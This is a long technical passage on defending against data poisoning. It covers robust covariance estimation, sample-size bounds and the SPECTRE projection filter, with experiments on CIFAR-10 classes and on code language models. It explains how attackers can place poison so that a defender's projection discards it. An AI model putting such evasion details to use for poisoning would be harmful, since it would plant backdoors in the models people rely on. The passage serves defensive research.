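A robust estimator can work with a number of examples proportional to d if running time does not matter. *Robust Covariance and Scatter Matrix Estimation under Huber's Contamination Model* (Chen, Gao and Ren, 2015) replaces averages with counts divided by n, which no single example can change by more than 1/n.

They score a candidate matrix Γ by its depth. For each direction u, they take the smaller of two shares: the share of examples with (u·x)² at most uᵀΓu and the share with (u·x)² at least uᵀΓu. The depth of Γ is the minimum of this value over all directions. It is close to one half when uᵀΓu is near the median of (u·x)² in every direction. For normal data this median is 0.455 times the variance, so the estimator takes the matrix with the greatest depth and divides it by 0.455.

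In the one-dimensional example, the median of x² over all 500 examples is about 0.51, which gives a variance estimate of 1.13, compared with the ordinary estimate of 1.75. Moving the poisoned examples from 4 to 4,000 would not change the median-based estimate, because their squares would still be above the median.

For ε below 1/5, Chen and colleagues prove that the absolute spectral error is at most a constant times the larger of √(d/n) and ε, plus a small term that depends on the probability of failure. The same bound holds for relative spectral error, because an invertible linear change of coordinates does not affect the depth. About d/ε² examples therefore give an error of order ε, as they would with clean data.

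The search over all directions is hard to compute. Diakonikolas and Kane describe a general method for means that replaces the infinitely many directions with a finite grid, but the number of directions required grows exponentially with d. If it were 2^d, 50 dimensions would take about 10¹⁵ directions. Chen and colleagues call their estimator challenging to compute in high dimension and recommend it for practical use only up to about ten dimensions.

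Unlimited computing power would not make the theorem apply to the full running example either, because it requires n to exceed a constant times d, and here d is four times n. In 50 dimensions, √(d/n) is 0.32, so the bound could at least be informative.

The gap between d and d² may be unavoidable for fast algorithms when the poison fraction is fixed. *Statistical Query Lower Bounds for Robust Estimation of High-Dimensional Gaussians* (Diakonikolas, Kane and Stewart, 2017) gives evidence for this. When poison is rare, *SoS Certificates for Sparse Singular Values and Their Applications* (2024) and *A fast and slightly robust covariance estimator* (2025) both get below d².

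### The rule in numbers

Without its constants and logarithms, the theorem requires n ≥ d²/ε². For the running example this is

2,048² / 0.05² ≈ 1.7 billion examples,

and the class has 500. The logarithms would make this far worse if the defender took them literally. With a failure probability of 10%, log⁵(d/(ετ)) is about 360,000.

Solving for the dimension gives the number of features that a class can support:

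k ≤ ε√n.

For 500 examples and ε = 5%, the limit is 1.1, so the guarantee covers only one dimension. For a CIFAR-10 class with 5,000 examples and ε = 10%, the limit is 7. Hayase and colleagues quote the theorem and acknowledge that real datasets have too few examples for it. They project the data to fewer dimensions, but found that a moderate choice of 60 dimensions can still fail completely.

The limit rises with the poison fraction ε because the theorem guarantees an error of about ε log(1/ε), so a larger ε means a less accurate estimate, which takes fewer examples. A defender can use this by overstating ε, since a guarantee against 20% poison also covers 5%. For 500 examples, assuming 20% instead of 5% raises the limit from one dimension to four, but the guaranteed error grows from 0.15 to 0.32, each times the unknown constant. The theorem may not apply at 20%, because it holds only for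 small ε.

Experiments suggest that the filter can work with far fewer examples than the theorem requires. Diakonikolas and colleagues (2017) tested it on simulated normal data with ε = 5% and 10 to 100 dimensions, using 200 examples per dimension. At 100 dimensions this is 20,000 examples, while the rule gives 4 million. In the higher dimensions, the filter's error exceeded that of the sample covariance of the clean examples alone by about 10⁻⁴, compared with 0.1 to 2 for the best competing method.

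This is good evidence that the filter can remove the effect of poison on samples well below the theoretical size, at least for the kinds of poison tested. It does not remove the error that comes from having few examples. Even with 19,000 clean examples in 100 dimensions, the sample covariance has a relative Frobenius error of about 0.7. And 200 examples per dimension is still a lot. At that ratio, the 500 examples in the running example would support only two dimensions.

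Knowing something about the structure of Σ can also reduce the number of examples needed. Ozminkowski and colleagues study normal data whose covariance belongs to a known restricted set, such as matrices with few large entries. They prove nearly optimal bounds on the absolute Frobenius error that depend on the size of this set rather than on the d² unknown entries. Their estimator chooses among candidate matrices in a tree using a series of pairwise tests. The bounds require ε below 1/32, or 1/64 if the mean is unknown, so they do not cover the running example, where ε is 5%.

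### Faster versions need as many examples

The 2016 filter runs in polynomial time, but the polynomial is large. The matrix in step 2 is d² × d², so for 2,048 features it has about 18 trillion entries and takes up 140 terabytes at eight bytes each. Diakonikolas and colleagues stopped their covariance experiments at 100 dimensions because they ran out of memory.

Cheng and colleagues avoid writing out this matrix. They treat covariance estimation as estimating the mean of the d² products in xxᵀ, and they compute with these products implicitly through fast matrix multiplication. Their algorithm starts with a rough upper bound on Σ and uses it to whiten the data. It then robustly estimates the mean of the products, uses the result to tighten the bound, and repeats. Once the bound is close to Σ, the whitened clean data are nearly standard normal, and the algorithm switches to a more precise version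 of the mean estimator.

For a fixed poison fraction, this reduces the running time from about d⁵ to about d^3.26, which is close to the time it takes to compute an ordinary covariance matrix from d² examples. But the running time also contains a factor that Li and Ye put at 1/ε⁸, or about 26 billion at ε = 5%. They removed this factor by applying a version of the quantum entropy score to the products.

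The table leaves out constants and logarithms of d and n. T is the time to compute the ordinary covariance of the same sample.

| Estimator | Examples | Error | Running time |
|---|---|---|---|
| Chen and colleagues | d/ε² | spectral, ε | exponential in d |
| Diakonikolas and colleagues (2016) | d²/ε² | relative Frobenius, ε log(1/ε) | d⁵ for fixed ε |
| Cheng and colleagues | d²/ε² | relative Frobenius, ε log(1/ε) | T log κ / ε⁸ |
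| Li and Ye | d²/ε² | relative Frobenius, ε log(1/ε) | T log κ |

The condition number κ affects only the running time, and only through its logarithm, which is 7.6 in the running example. The faster algorithms save time and memory when a class has millions of examples. With 500 examples, a simpler way to avoid the enormous matrix is to compute the same non-zero eigenvalues from a 500-by-500 table based on the squared inner products of the whitened examples. This takes a laptop less than a second.

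## When fewer than quadratically many examples are enough

For a modest relative spectral error, about d examples are enough if running time does not matter, but the fast filter needs on the order of d². No one can currently prove that every fast algorithm needs that many, because such a proof would also settle the P versus NP problem. Theorists have instead proved that several broad families of algorithms fail on one carefully poisoned dataset. That dataset becomes easier as the fraction of poisoned examples shrinks, and two recent estimators use this to work with nearly d examples.

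### A poisoned class with the covariance of clean data

In this dataset, poisoned and clean examples differ only along a single random direction v. Perpendicular to v, the whole class follows a standard normal distribution. Along v, the clean examples have variance much less than one, and poisoned examples on both sides raise the variance of the whole class to one. Diakonikolas, Kane and Stewart devised this construction, and *Sum-of-Squares Lower Bounds for Non-Gaussian Component Analysis* (Diakonikolas, Karmalkar and colleagues, 2024) gives explicit values for it. At ε = 5%, the paper's formula gives a clean variance along v of 0.158 and two equal groups of poisoned examples, centered at 4 and −4, each with variance one. Both groups are about ten clean standard deviations from the clean mean.

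The variance of the whole class along v is

0.95 × 0.158 + 0.05 × (16 + 1) = 1.00,

the same as in every other direction. The mean and the average cube are zero, so the first three moments match those of a standard normal distribution. Whitening by the covariance of this class changes nothing, and all directions tie for the top. An estimate of the clean covariance Σ that was accurate to within a factor of two would expose v, because it would be at most 0.32 along v and at least 0.5 in every perpendicular direction. Estimating Σ this well is therefore at least as hard as finding v.

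The poisoned data first differ from a normal distribution in the fourth moment. The average fourth power along v is 17.8, compared with 3 for a standard normal distribution, so a defender who knew v would notice the poison at once. But a random direction in 2,048 dimensions is almost perpendicular to v, and the average fourth power along it exceeds 3 by only about 0.00001. A fast search has to combine the averages of all products of four features, which takes about d² examples. Diakonikolas, Karmalkar and colleagues show more generally that if the first difference from a normal distribution is in the mth moment, known fast methods need about d^(m/2) examples.

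### Evidence from three families of algorithms

A statistical-query algorithm submits a bounded function of one example and receives the function's average over the distribution, to within a tolerance γ. It never sees individual examples. An average over n examples fluctuates by about 1/√n, so answering such a query from data takes about 1/γ² examples. Many standard methods fit this description, including eigenvector computations, moment methods and the 2016 filter.

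Diakonikolas, Kane and Stewart prove a lower bound for statistical-query algorithms that estimate Σ to within a factor of two when the poison fraction is of order 1/log d. Any such algorithm must either make 2^Ω(d^(c/3)) queries or use a tolerance that takes about d^(2−5c) examples to achieve, where c is any constant between 0 and 1/6. A small c brings the number of examples close to d². In the proof, the algorithm must find a hidden direction. A high-dimensional space contains exponentially many candidates that are nearly perpendicular to one another, and a query with a coarse tolerance can rule out only a few of them.

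This theorem relies on no unproved assumption, but it puts a lower bound on running time rather than on the information needed. A statistical-query algorithm can succeed with order d examples if it makes exponentially many queries. The theorem also describes how the number of required queries grows with d, and it gives no useful number at practical sizes. With c close to 1/6 and the unknown constant set to one, it requires only about three queries for 2,048 features.

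A low-degree test can also combine different examples. It computes one polynomial from all nd numbers in the dataset and uses the value to decide whether the data contain poison. The degree is usually limited to a power of log n. The polynomial is useful if its average on poisoned data is large compared with its root mean square on clean data. A low-degree lower bound is a proof that no polynomial of the permitted degree achieves this. The unproved low-degree conjecture is that every polynomial-time algorithm then fails too.

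Sum-of-squares algorithms replace the search for v with an easier search for a table of numbers that could be the averages, over some collection of solutions v, of all polynomials in the coordinates of v up to a degree D. The table must satisfy the equations that v would satisfy and give every squared polynomial a non-negative average. For fixed D, convex optimization takes polynomial time to either find such a table or show that none exists, in which case there is no hidden direction.

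Diakonikolas, Karmalkar and colleagues prove that this approach also needs nearly d² examples to estimate a covariance to within a constant factor. For any fixed δ > 0, a valid table exists with high probability when there are fewer than d^(2−2δ) clean examples, so the algorithm cannot rule out a hidden poisoned direction in data that have none. This holds even if D grows with d, provided it grows more slowly than √(log d / log log d), and the algorithm already takes more than polynomial time when D grows. Their proof method implies the corresponding low-degree and statistical-query bounds, so this result is the strongest evidence of the three.

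Some fast algorithms fall outside these families. If the data take only a few exact values along v, methods that search for short vectors in a lattice can find v from about d examples, however many moments match. Diakonikolas, Karmalkar and colleagues note that a small amount of noise makes these methods fail, so they don't work on the normal groups above. The proof also does not formally cover sum-of-squares programs with extra variables that mark which examples are poisoned. Several robust estimators use such variables, although the researchers expect them to add little power.

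For a poison filter, the bigger limitation is that the bounds concern the worst possible attacker, who knows the clean variance along v and places the poison so that it exactly fills the gap. An ordinary attack, such as changing one pixel in pictures of trucks, isn't tuned this way, so a filter may catch it with far fewer than d² examples. A guarantee against every attack with a fixed share of poison probably needs about d² examples if the filter is to run fast.

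### How rare poison lowers the requirement

If the poison fraction ε shrinks, the attacker has to put the poisoned examples farther out, at a distance of about 1/√ε, to fill the same gap in variance. The inner product of two poisoned examples is then about 1/ε in size, compared with about √d for two clean examples, which arises from chance alone.

A simplified calculation, adapted from a worked example in *SoS Certificates for Sparse Singular Values and Their Applications* (Diakonikolas, Hopkins, Pensia and Tiegel, December 2024), leads from here to the new requirement:

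1. Make an n-by-n table of the squared inner products of all pairs of examples, and subtract d, the average for clean pairs. Clean entries now fluctuate around zero by about d.
2. The εn poisoned examples form a block of (εn)² entries, each about 1/ε². The block adds up to about n².
3. By chance, some block of εn clean examples also has a large total. After a correction for unusually long examples, the largest such total is at most about εd·n^(3/2).
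4. The poisoned block stands out if n² is larger than εd·n^(3/2), which means that n is larger than ε²d².

The actual theorem applies when ε is below a small constant. For any fixed δ above 0, about

ε²d^(2+2δ) + d^(1+δ)

examples, up to logarithms, are enough to estimate the variance in every direction to within 10%. The running time is n^O(1/δ). The best earlier polynomial-time method needed about εd² examples. A low-degree lower bound of about ε²d² + d nearly matches the new result. Its first term comes from the hidden-direction dataset with the poison moved outwards, and any method at all needs the second.

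The estimator relies on a property called resilience, which means that in a large enough clean sample, no small subset of examples accounts for much of the variance in any direction. In its idealized form, the estimator searches for a repaired dataset that differs from the observed one in at most εn examples and in which no 2εn examples contribute more than a share α of the variance in any direction.

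The original clean sample meets both conditions, so the search has at least one solution. Any other solution differs from the clean sample in at most 2εn examples. Those examples contribute at most a fraction α of the variance in either dataset, so the two covariances differ by only a small multiple of α. The defender can therefore use any solution, even one that misidentifies some of the poisoned examples.

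The covariance can be estimated more accurately when the poison is rarer. With ε = 5%, the 2εn examples in the argument are 10% of the class. In a single direction, the most extreme 10% of a normal sample contribute 44% of the variance, so even one-dimensional data allow only a loose bound. With ε = 0.5%, the 2εn examples are 1% of the class, and the most extreme 1% of a normal sample contribute 8% of the variance.

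Checking every subset in every direction would take exponential time, so the algorithm needs a certificate, which is a quickly computable upper bound that holds for all subsets and directions. The earlier certificate used fourth powers. By the Cauchy–Schwarz inequality, the share of the variance that εn whitened examples contribute along a direction is at most √ε times the square root of the average fourth power of all the examples' projections onto that direction. A fast algorithm can certify that this average is at most about 1 + d²/n in every direction, so the share is small once n is well above εd².

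Diakonikolas, Hopkins and colleagues replace the fourth powers with products of inner products around longer cycles of examples. An example with an unusually large norm makes all its inner products larger and can outweigh the others, so they separate out these effects before bounding the rest. Longer cycles permit a smaller δ but take more time.

This reduction applies only if the required accuracy stays fixed. For a relative spectral error of α, the first term becomes ε²d^(2+2δ)/α⁴, and α must be at least a constant times √ε. At α = √ε, the factor ε²/α⁴ equals one, so the requirement returns to about d². The full theorem also requires α to be below 0.1, which limits ε to less than 1% even if all unstated constants are one. Pooling classes could meet this limit, but the running example does not. The running time is also prohibitive, at about 10²⁷ steps for 500 examples with δ = 0.1 and a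 constant of one in the exponent.

### A fast estimator that compares pairs

If ε is well below 1/√d, the inner product of two poisoned examples is much larger than that of two clean ones, so each pair is informative by itself. Duchi, Haque and Kuditipudi use this in *A fast and slightly robust covariance estimator* (February 2025). Their algorithm assumes that the clean mean is zero and repeats the following steps:

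1. Split the remaining examples into two fixed halves and compute the covariance of each.
2. Compute the Mahalanobis length of every example under the covariance of the other half, and delete any example that exceeds a cut-off.
3. Within each half, whiten by the covariance of the other half and look for pairs whose inner product exceeds a threshold of order 1/ε in absolute value. Flag both examples of each such pair.
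4. Find the direction in which the flagged examples contribute the largest share of the variance. If this share is small, stop and return the covariance of all remaining examples.
5. Otherwise, delete flagged examples at random, with probabilities proportional to their squared whitened components along that direction.

Splitting the data prevents an example from inflating the covariance used to measure it. Poison in the other half can still inflate that covariance and distort the inner products of clean examples, so some flagged examples will be clean. Duchi and colleagues prove that these clean flagged examples make up at most about ε + ε²d of the sample, up to logarithms. If this fraction is small, resilience ensures that they contribute little variance in any direction. A large share in step 4 must then come from poison, so step 5 deletes more poisoned than clean examples on average. The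 expected number of rounds is at most 2εn, or 50 in the running example.

If the clean data have tails no heavier than those of a normal distribution, up to a constant, the algorithm's relative spectral error is at most 1/2 with probability at least 3/4. It needs a number of examples proportional to d, up to logarithmic factors, and runs in time roughly (n + d)^2.9, which is far faster than the sum-of-squares estimator. But the algorithm "fails catastrophically", in the words of Duchi and colleagues, once ε reaches the order of 1/√d.

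At ε = 5%, 1/ε is 20. Two clean examples have an inner product of about 7 in 50 dimensions, 20 in 400 dimensions and 45 in 2,048. The condition ε < 1/√k therefore allows up to 400 dimensions, but at 400 a clean pair has about the same inner product as a poisoned pair. Ignoring constants, the bound on how many clean examples are flagged is 17.5% of the class in 50 dimensions and more than the whole class in 400.

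The theorem's actual constants are stricter. Its error bound contains the factor 1/(1 − 8εt), where t is the threshold for inner products. At ε = 5%, t would have to be below 2.5, but most clean pairs exceed that in 50 dimensions. The theorem therefore gives no guarantee for the running example, even after projection to 50 dimensions.

The condition is even stricter for heavy-tailed features. If only the fourth moments of the clean data are bounded, ε has to be below about d^(−3/4), which allows at most about 54 dimensions at ε = 5%, ignoring constant factors.

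An error of 1/2 may also be too large for a poison filter. The clean variance can be as high as 2 in some direction after whitening with such an estimate. In the running example, an estimate that is 50% too high along the poisoned direction reduces the whitened variance there from 2.71 to 1.8, so a clean direction can have the largest variance. An estimate accurate to within 10% would keep the variance at 2.46 or more in the poisoned direction and at 1.11 or less in every clean direction. These figures ignore sampling error in the whitened data.

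### The price of skipping whitening

Some robust methods avoid estimating Σ. One example is in linear regression, where the task is to predict a number y from a feature vector x using a list of coefficients β, and an attacker may have changed both x and y in some examples. In *On efficient robust regression with subquadratic samples*, Adil, Błasiok and colleagues (2026) analyse an algorithm that alternates between fitting β and filtering out suspicious examples. They prove that about d/ε⁴ normally distributed examples are enough, whereas the previous analysis of the same algorithm needed on the order of d².

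In return, the prediction error grows with the condition number κ. It is proportional to √(εκ) times the standard deviation of the noise in y, and the guarantee holds only if εκ is below a constant.

Adil and colleagues explain the role of κ through gradient descent, which improves β in small steps. On clean data, the average step is proportional to Σ times the current error in β. If the largest variance is one, this step can be κ times shorter than the error when the error lies along a direction of low variance. A robust average of the steps has an uncertainty in every direction of about √ε times the error. The uncertainty can therefore reach √ε·κ times the length of the step, so the descent may stall unless ε is below about 1/κ². An analysis in whitened units relaxes this condition to ε below about 1/κ.

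Two lower bounds suggest that the dependence on κ is real. When εκ is small, a statistical-query algorithm needs on the order of d² examples to make the error much smaller than √(εκ). When εκ is large, low-degree tests need about the smaller of dε²κ² and ε²d² examples to do much better than always predicting zero. With quadratically many examples, an algorithm can achieve an error that does not depend on κ. *Sample-Optimal Private Regression in Polynomial Time* (Anderson, Bakshi and colleagues, 2025) describes one that needs about d²/α² examples for a prediction error of α, plus more to protect the privacy of individuals in the data.

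The same choice arises when a poison filter estimates the clean mean. Without whitening, a robust mean has an error of about √ε times the largest standard deviation, and this error can lie in any direction. If it lies in the direction of least variance, it amounts to √(εκ) clean standard deviations. For the running example, εκ is 102, so the estimated mean could be about 10 clean standard deviations off, while the poison shift is only 6. Estimating the mean accurately in clean standard deviations is no easier than estimating the covariance, at least for low-degree tests. Diakonikolas, Hopkins and colleagues prove a bound of about ε²d² examples for this task too.

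Projection reduces κ but does not remove the problem. If the defender keeps the top 50 principal directions, κ is 50 and εκ is 2.5, still above one. The poison lies along the hundredth direction, and including that direction raises κ to at least 100 and εκ to at least 5. To bring εκ down to one, the defender would have to keep only the top 20 directions, which do not contain the poison.

The factor 1/ε⁴ is another obstacle for regression. At ε = 5% it is 160,000, so the linear method needs 8 million examples in 50 dimensions, ignoring constant factors. A quadratic requirement of d²/ε² would be 1 million. The linear method needs fewer examples only when d is greater than 1/ε², which is 400 here.

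### What 500 examples can support

The table compares the requirements for covariance estimation at ε = 5%, with all constants and logarithms left out and δ set to zero.

| Estimator | Examples required | For 2,048 features | Dimensions for 500 examples |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2016 filter, relative Frobenius error of order ε log(1/ε) | d²/ε² | 1.7 billion | 1 |
| Fast estimators, constant relative spectral error | d² | 4.2 million | 22 |
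| Earlier estimator for rare poison | εd² + d | 212,000 | 90 |
| Diakonikolas, Hopkins and colleagues | ε²d² + d | 12,500 | 290 |
| Any method, constant relative spectral error | d | 2,048 | 500 |

Part of the improvement from 1 dimension to 290 comes from accepting a larger error. The figure of 290 also depends on leaving out constants. Even without poison, the sample covariance of 500 examples in 290 dimensions has a relative spectral error of about 2.1. With 500 clean examples, an error of 50% is achievable in up to 25 dimensions, and an error of 10% in only one. At this class size, the constants matter more than the difference between d² and ε²d².

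Below n = d, more computing time cannot help, because the examples do not span every direction. With 500 examples, even if all of them were clean, no test could reliably distinguish data with variance one in every direction from data with variance zero in one random direction and one in the rest. Without further assumptions about Σ, no method can achieve a small relative spectral error in all 2,048 directions, so a defender with 500 examples has to either give up some directions or assume something about their variance.

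## Projecting to fewer dimensions before whitening

SPECTRE (Hayase et al., 2021) keeps at most about a hundred dimensions and estimates the clean covariance only there. Filters from 2025 and 2026 reuse or rearrange parts of this procedure. The number of dimensions is difficult to choose because keeping too few can discard the poison, while keeping too many can bring back the estimation problems that projection should avoid.

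### The projection in SPECTRE

The defender chooses a number of dimensions k and then takes five steps:

1. Subtract the class mean from every feature vector, including the poisoned ones.
2. Find the top k principal directions of the whole class and keep only each example's coordinates along them.
3. Run the 2017 version of the robust filter on these k coordinates to estimate the clean mean and covariance.
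4. Whiten every example with the two estimates.
5. Compute the quantum entropy scores and delete the 1.5εn examples with the highest ones.

In the running example, projecting from 2,048 features to k = 50 reduces the number of distinct covariance entries from 2.1 million to 1,275 and shrinks the large matrix inside the robust filter from 140 terabytes to 50 megabytes. With ten examples per dimension, the sample covariance is now invertible. The estimator's theorem still does not apply, because it requires k ≤ ε√n, which limits k to 1 here.

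### When the poison survives

Step 2 uses the whole class, so the poisoned examples help to determine which directions the defender keeps. Suppose that the poisoned and clean groups have the same covariance Σ, and that their means differ by s units along a principal direction where the clean variance is λ. The covariance of the class is then Σ plus a term along that direction only. The principal directions stay the same, and the variance along the poisoned one rises to

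λ + ε(1 − ε)s².

The projection keeps the poisoned direction if this value exceeds the kth largest variance among the other directions. Otherwise the two groups have the same mean after projection, and whitening cannot separate them again.

In the running example, the poisoned direction has a variance of 2.71 and ranks 37th. The defender discards it with k = 20, because the twentieth direction has a variance of 5, but keeps it with k = 50.

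The table shows the effect of k for 500 examples and ε = 5%. The third column gives the smallest shift along the hundredth direction that survives the projection. The last column gives the relative spectral error of the sample covariance on clean normal data, which would remain even with a perfect defence against poison.

| k | Variance to exceed | Smallest surviving shift | Error from sample size alone |
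|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 10 | 13.8 | 0.30 |
| 20 | 5 | 9.2 | 0.44 |
| 50 | 2 | 4.6 | 0.73 |
| 100 | 0.99 | any | 1.09 |

Rarer poison needs a larger k. If only 5 of the 500 examples were poisoned, with the same shift of 6, the variance along the poisoned direction would be 1.36. That direction would rank 74th, so projecting with k = 50 would discard it.

Le and colleagues saw a similar pattern in 2025 with an unwhitened filter for models of program code. They varied the number of top directions in the outlier score from 1 to 50. With 1% of the training data poisoned, the attack succeeded 98% of the time on average when the score used one to three directions and 11% of the time when it used ten or more. At poison rates of 5% and 10%, fewer directions worked slightly better, but the differences were within the margins of error. On a newer model, Qwen2.5-Coder, a configuration with 50 directions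 instead of 10 halved the success rate of two attacks at 1% poison and made no difference to a third.

Whether the poison survives projection depends on its shift in the original units, while detection after whitening depends on its shift in clean standard deviations. An attacker can therefore choose a shift that would be detectable after whitening but is lost in the projection. At ε = 5%, a shift of 6 clean standard deviations multiplies the variance along its direction by 2.71, whatever that direction's rank. With clean variances of 100/j, k = 50 preserves such a shift along any of the first 135 principal directions and loses it along the other 1,913. Along the last direction, the poison would rank 756th, beyond any k that 500 examples can support. In the attacks that Hayase and colleagues mainly studied, the poison was usually visible within the top hundred directions, but an attacker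 does not have to put it there.

These rankings also assume an unlimited sample. With 500 examples, the estimated principal directions only partly line up with the true ones. By standard random-matrix formulas, the top 50 estimated directions contain about 60% of the squared poison shift in the running example. About 15% lies outside the space that the 500 examples span, so no choice of k can recover it.

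### Why keeping more directions can hurt

Hayase and colleagues found that setting k to 100 and accepting a noisier covariance can fail badly. They attribute the failures to clean data with heavy tails along the lower-ranked directions.

Heavy-tailed features can cause the robust filter to remove clean images. For example, suppose a feature is zero for 99% of the clean images and has the same positive value for the other 1%. Its average fourth power, measured around its mean, is about 98 times its squared variance, compared with 3 times for a normal feature. A filter based on large fourth powers can't distinguish these images from a 1% poisoned group. If the filter removes them, it underestimates the clean variance along that feature. Whitening then stretches the feature, and the quantum entropy score gives it a large weight, so the defender deletes clean images.

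Having few examples has a similar effect even if the clean data are normal, because a single clean example can add about k²/(2n) to the mean square that the filter checks. With 500 examples, this amount grows from about 0.4 at k = 20 to 10 at k = 100.

Two attacks on CIFAR-10 show that no fixed k is safe. In one, the attacker used a generative network to alter 500 images of the target class so that they were hard to classify but kept plausible labels. The defender needs k to be at most 55 to remove nearly all of them. In the other, the attacker added 31 truck images, each marked with one of two triggers, and the defender needs k to be at least 85. The survival condition explains the second requirement, because 31 images among about 5,000 add very little variance to any direction.

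In 2022, Wang and colleagues, two of whom had worked on SPECTRE, reused the projection for federated learning, in which many clients train a shared model without handing over their data. They wrote that the projection's purpose in this setting is to save computation, and that it is "less critical" to the filter's performance. The type of data may explain why it matters less. Each client sends the average feature vector of its target-label images, and these averages are closer to normally distributed than the feature vectors of single images, so the heavy tails that make a large k dangerous would be weaker.

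### Selecting k without knowing which examples are poisoned

A defender cannot count how much poison each k removes. Hayase and colleagues use a substitute that they can compute from the data. For every k up to a chosen maximum, they do the following:

1. Run the whole filter with that k and delete its quota of 1.5εn examples.
2. Compute the ordinary covariance of the remaining examples in the k dimensions.
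3. Whiten the full class by this covariance, including the examples deleted in step 1.
4. Average the quantum entropy scores over the full class.

They then choose the k with the highest average. If the filter deleted the poison, the covariance in step 2 is nearly clean, and the poison stands out when it returns in step 3. If the filter deleted clean examples instead, the poison still contributes to the covariance, and whitening hides it.

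Suppose, in the running example, that the sample is unlimited and the filter catches all the poison whenever the projection keeps the poison's direction. With the usual setting α = 4, the average score is about 1 at k = 20, where the projection has discarded the poison. It is 2.03 at k = 37, 1.90 at k = 50 and 1.61 at k = 100. The average falls after k = 37 because each additional clean direction lowers it. The procedure therefore tends to select the smallest k that still keeps the poison, which is sensible when the estimation error grows with k.

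Hayase and colleagues compared this selection with two fixed choices and with the best k for each attack, which they could find because they knew which examples were poisoned.

| Choice of k | Mean share of poison removed | Share removed in the worst case |
|---|---|---|
| 20 for every attack | 76.5% | 0% |
| 100 for every attack | 86.8% | 4.0% |
| Selected by average score | 98.2% | 87.1% |
| Best k in hindsight | 98.6% | 90.3% |

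Selecting k gives results nearly as good as the best possible k, and it prevents the total failures that occur with the fixed choices. It requires one full run of the filter for each candidate k.

The procedure needs a value for the poison fraction ε, both to run the robust estimator and to set the number of deletions. The number of deletions may not have to be exact, since in three pixel attacks the share of poison removed hardly changed once the filter deleted at least as many examples as the attacker had planted. But a defender who does not know whether ε is 0.5% or 10% cannot make even a rough guess.

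More recent filters try to infer the amount of poison. *TraceGuard* (Li, Xiao et al., 2026) ranks image–text pairs by several measures of suspicion and searches for a cut-off above which the rankings agree. Across 19 attack configurations, it removed an average of 98.4% of the poisoned examples and 5.4% of the clean ones without being given the poison rate. It also removed examples from datasets that contained no poison. It does not estimate a covariance, so it is an alternative to SPECTRE's pipeline rather than a way to choose k within it.

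Selecting k by the average score also assumes that the poison is the most conspicuous group in the class. An unusual but genuine kind of deer photograph could also raise the score, because the filter would delete those photographs and the remaining covariance would lack their variance. Hayase and colleagues have some evidence that this is uncommon. They used the same score to identify which of the ten CIFAR-10 classes the attacker had targeted, and they were right for every attack that succeeded more than 33% of the time, so unusual groups in the nine clean classes never outscored the poison in those cases. Classes of 500 are harder because chance produces stronger apparent groups in small samples, and their experiments did not include classes that small.

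No choice of k helps if the hidden layer does not separate the poisoned images from the clean ones. The worst case of 87.1% does not cover the additional experiments in the SPECTRE study, in which Hayase and colleagues varied the source and target classes. With 125 poisoned images divided among three triggers, the filter removed none of the deer labelled as cars, none of the frogs labelled as birds, and one of the dogs labelled as cats. Without a defence, these attacks succeeded 54%, 21% and 53% of the time. The researchers suspect that the network had already merged the clean and poisoned images at an earlier layer.

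Hou, Luo and colleagues (2024) address this problem in *FLARE* by using all the hidden layers. They found that the layer at which poison separates from clean data varies by attack. Their method collects unusually large or small activations from every layer, reduces the dimension, and adaptively drops features from the last few layers that mainly distinguish categories. It then splits the whole dataset into two clusters and treats the more stable one as poison. *FLARE* therefore selects a subspace by the layers the features come from, rather than by variance as SPECTRE does.

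### What robust whitening adds after projection

Hayase and colleagues tested whether an ordinary covariance estimate is good enough once the data have only k dimensions. They removed parts of their method while still selecting k adaptively. The table shows how many poisoned images each version removed in seven of their 18 tests. The periodic triggers are faint stripes across the image. The "perturbed" images belong to the target class and keep their true label, but the attacker has made them harder to classify and added a patch to each corner.

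| Attack | Poisoned images | No whitening | Ordinary covariance | Robust covariance |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| One pixel trigger | 500 | 471 | 471 | 500 |
| One pixel trigger | 250 | 131 | 203 | 249 |
| One pixel trigger | 125 | 0 | 51 | 124 |
| One periodic trigger | 250 | 2 | 105 | 248 |
| Two periodic triggers | 500 | 457 | 407 | 493 |
| Two periodic triggers | 125 | 0 | 0 | 124 |
| Perturbed images | 125 | 1 | 125 | 125 |

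The robust version removed at least as many poisoned images as either alternative in all 18 tests. The difference was largest for small groups of pixel and periodic poison. Whitening by the ordinary covariance was already enough against the perturbed images.

With the ordinary covariance, the quantum entropy score reduces to squared length, so the fourth column shows how well squared length works when the poison partly masks itself. In the pixel attacks, this version caught 94% of 500 poisoned images but only 41% of 125. Masking alone would have the opposite effect, because a smaller group distorts the covariance less. A likely reason for the drop is that the network learns a rarer trigger less strongly, which leaves a smaller shift in the features. The filter also has a smaller quota of deletions for the smaller group.

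These results are strong evidence for robust whitening at about 5,000 examples per class, although each poisoned dataset had only one training run. They provide less evidence about the value of projection, because Hayase and colleagues compared different values of k but reported no run on all 4,096 features and did not compare projection with other ways of stabilising a covariance estimate.

### Robust principal component analysis

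SPECTRE chooses its directions from data that include the poison, which looks like a weakness. *Streaming robust covariance estimation and sequential outlier detection* (2026) notes that standard principal component analysis does not protect against masking. Robust principal component analysis is instead designed to estimate the top directions of the clean data's covariance from contaminated data.

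Existing robust PCA algorithms are fast enough. According to *Nearly-Linear Time and Streaming Algorithms for Outlier-Robust PCA* (2023), earlier methods with nearly optimal error took time proportional to nd². For 500 examples and 2,048 features, this is about two billion operations, or a few seconds. *Black-Box k-to-1-PCA Reductions* (2024) extends a robust method for finding one direction to k directions by repeatedly finding the top direction and removing it from the data.

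Hayase and colleagues nevertheless saw no improvement when they replaced their projection with a robust one. A possible reason, based on the survival condition, is that the poison's extra variance lifts its direction into the top k, but a robust method is designed to ignore that variance. In the running example, the poisoned direction ranks 37th in the whole class but only 100th in the clean covariance, so a perfect robust method with k = 50 would discard it. To keep it, the defender would need at least 100 directions, which leaves only five examples per direction.

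The usual guarantee concerns the total variance that the chosen directions capture, so even k = 100 would not be safe under it. The hundredth direction contains 0.2% of the clean variance in the top hundred, so a subspace could capture 99% of the possible variance and still miss that direction.

*ORAN-DEFEND* (Uddin, Lotfi and colleagues, 2026) shows the same effect in a different kind of defence, which protects software that controls mobile phone networks. The defence removes triggers from incoming measurements at run time by projecting each set of 160 numbers onto 20 principal directions of normal operation. It works if the trigger lies outside those directions. Against an attack called BadRL, it restored 99.9% of the lost performance with directions computed from clean data. When 10% of the data were contaminated, it restored nothing, because the directions included the trigger.

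Uddin and colleagues treat absorbing the trigger as a failure, because the projection then lets it through. A poison filter, however, needs the projection to absorb the trigger, because it can only find poison in directions that it keeps. Contamination did not always have this effect. It raised the recovery from 0% to 33% for another of their attacks, and it made no difference for triggers confined to directions outside normal operation.

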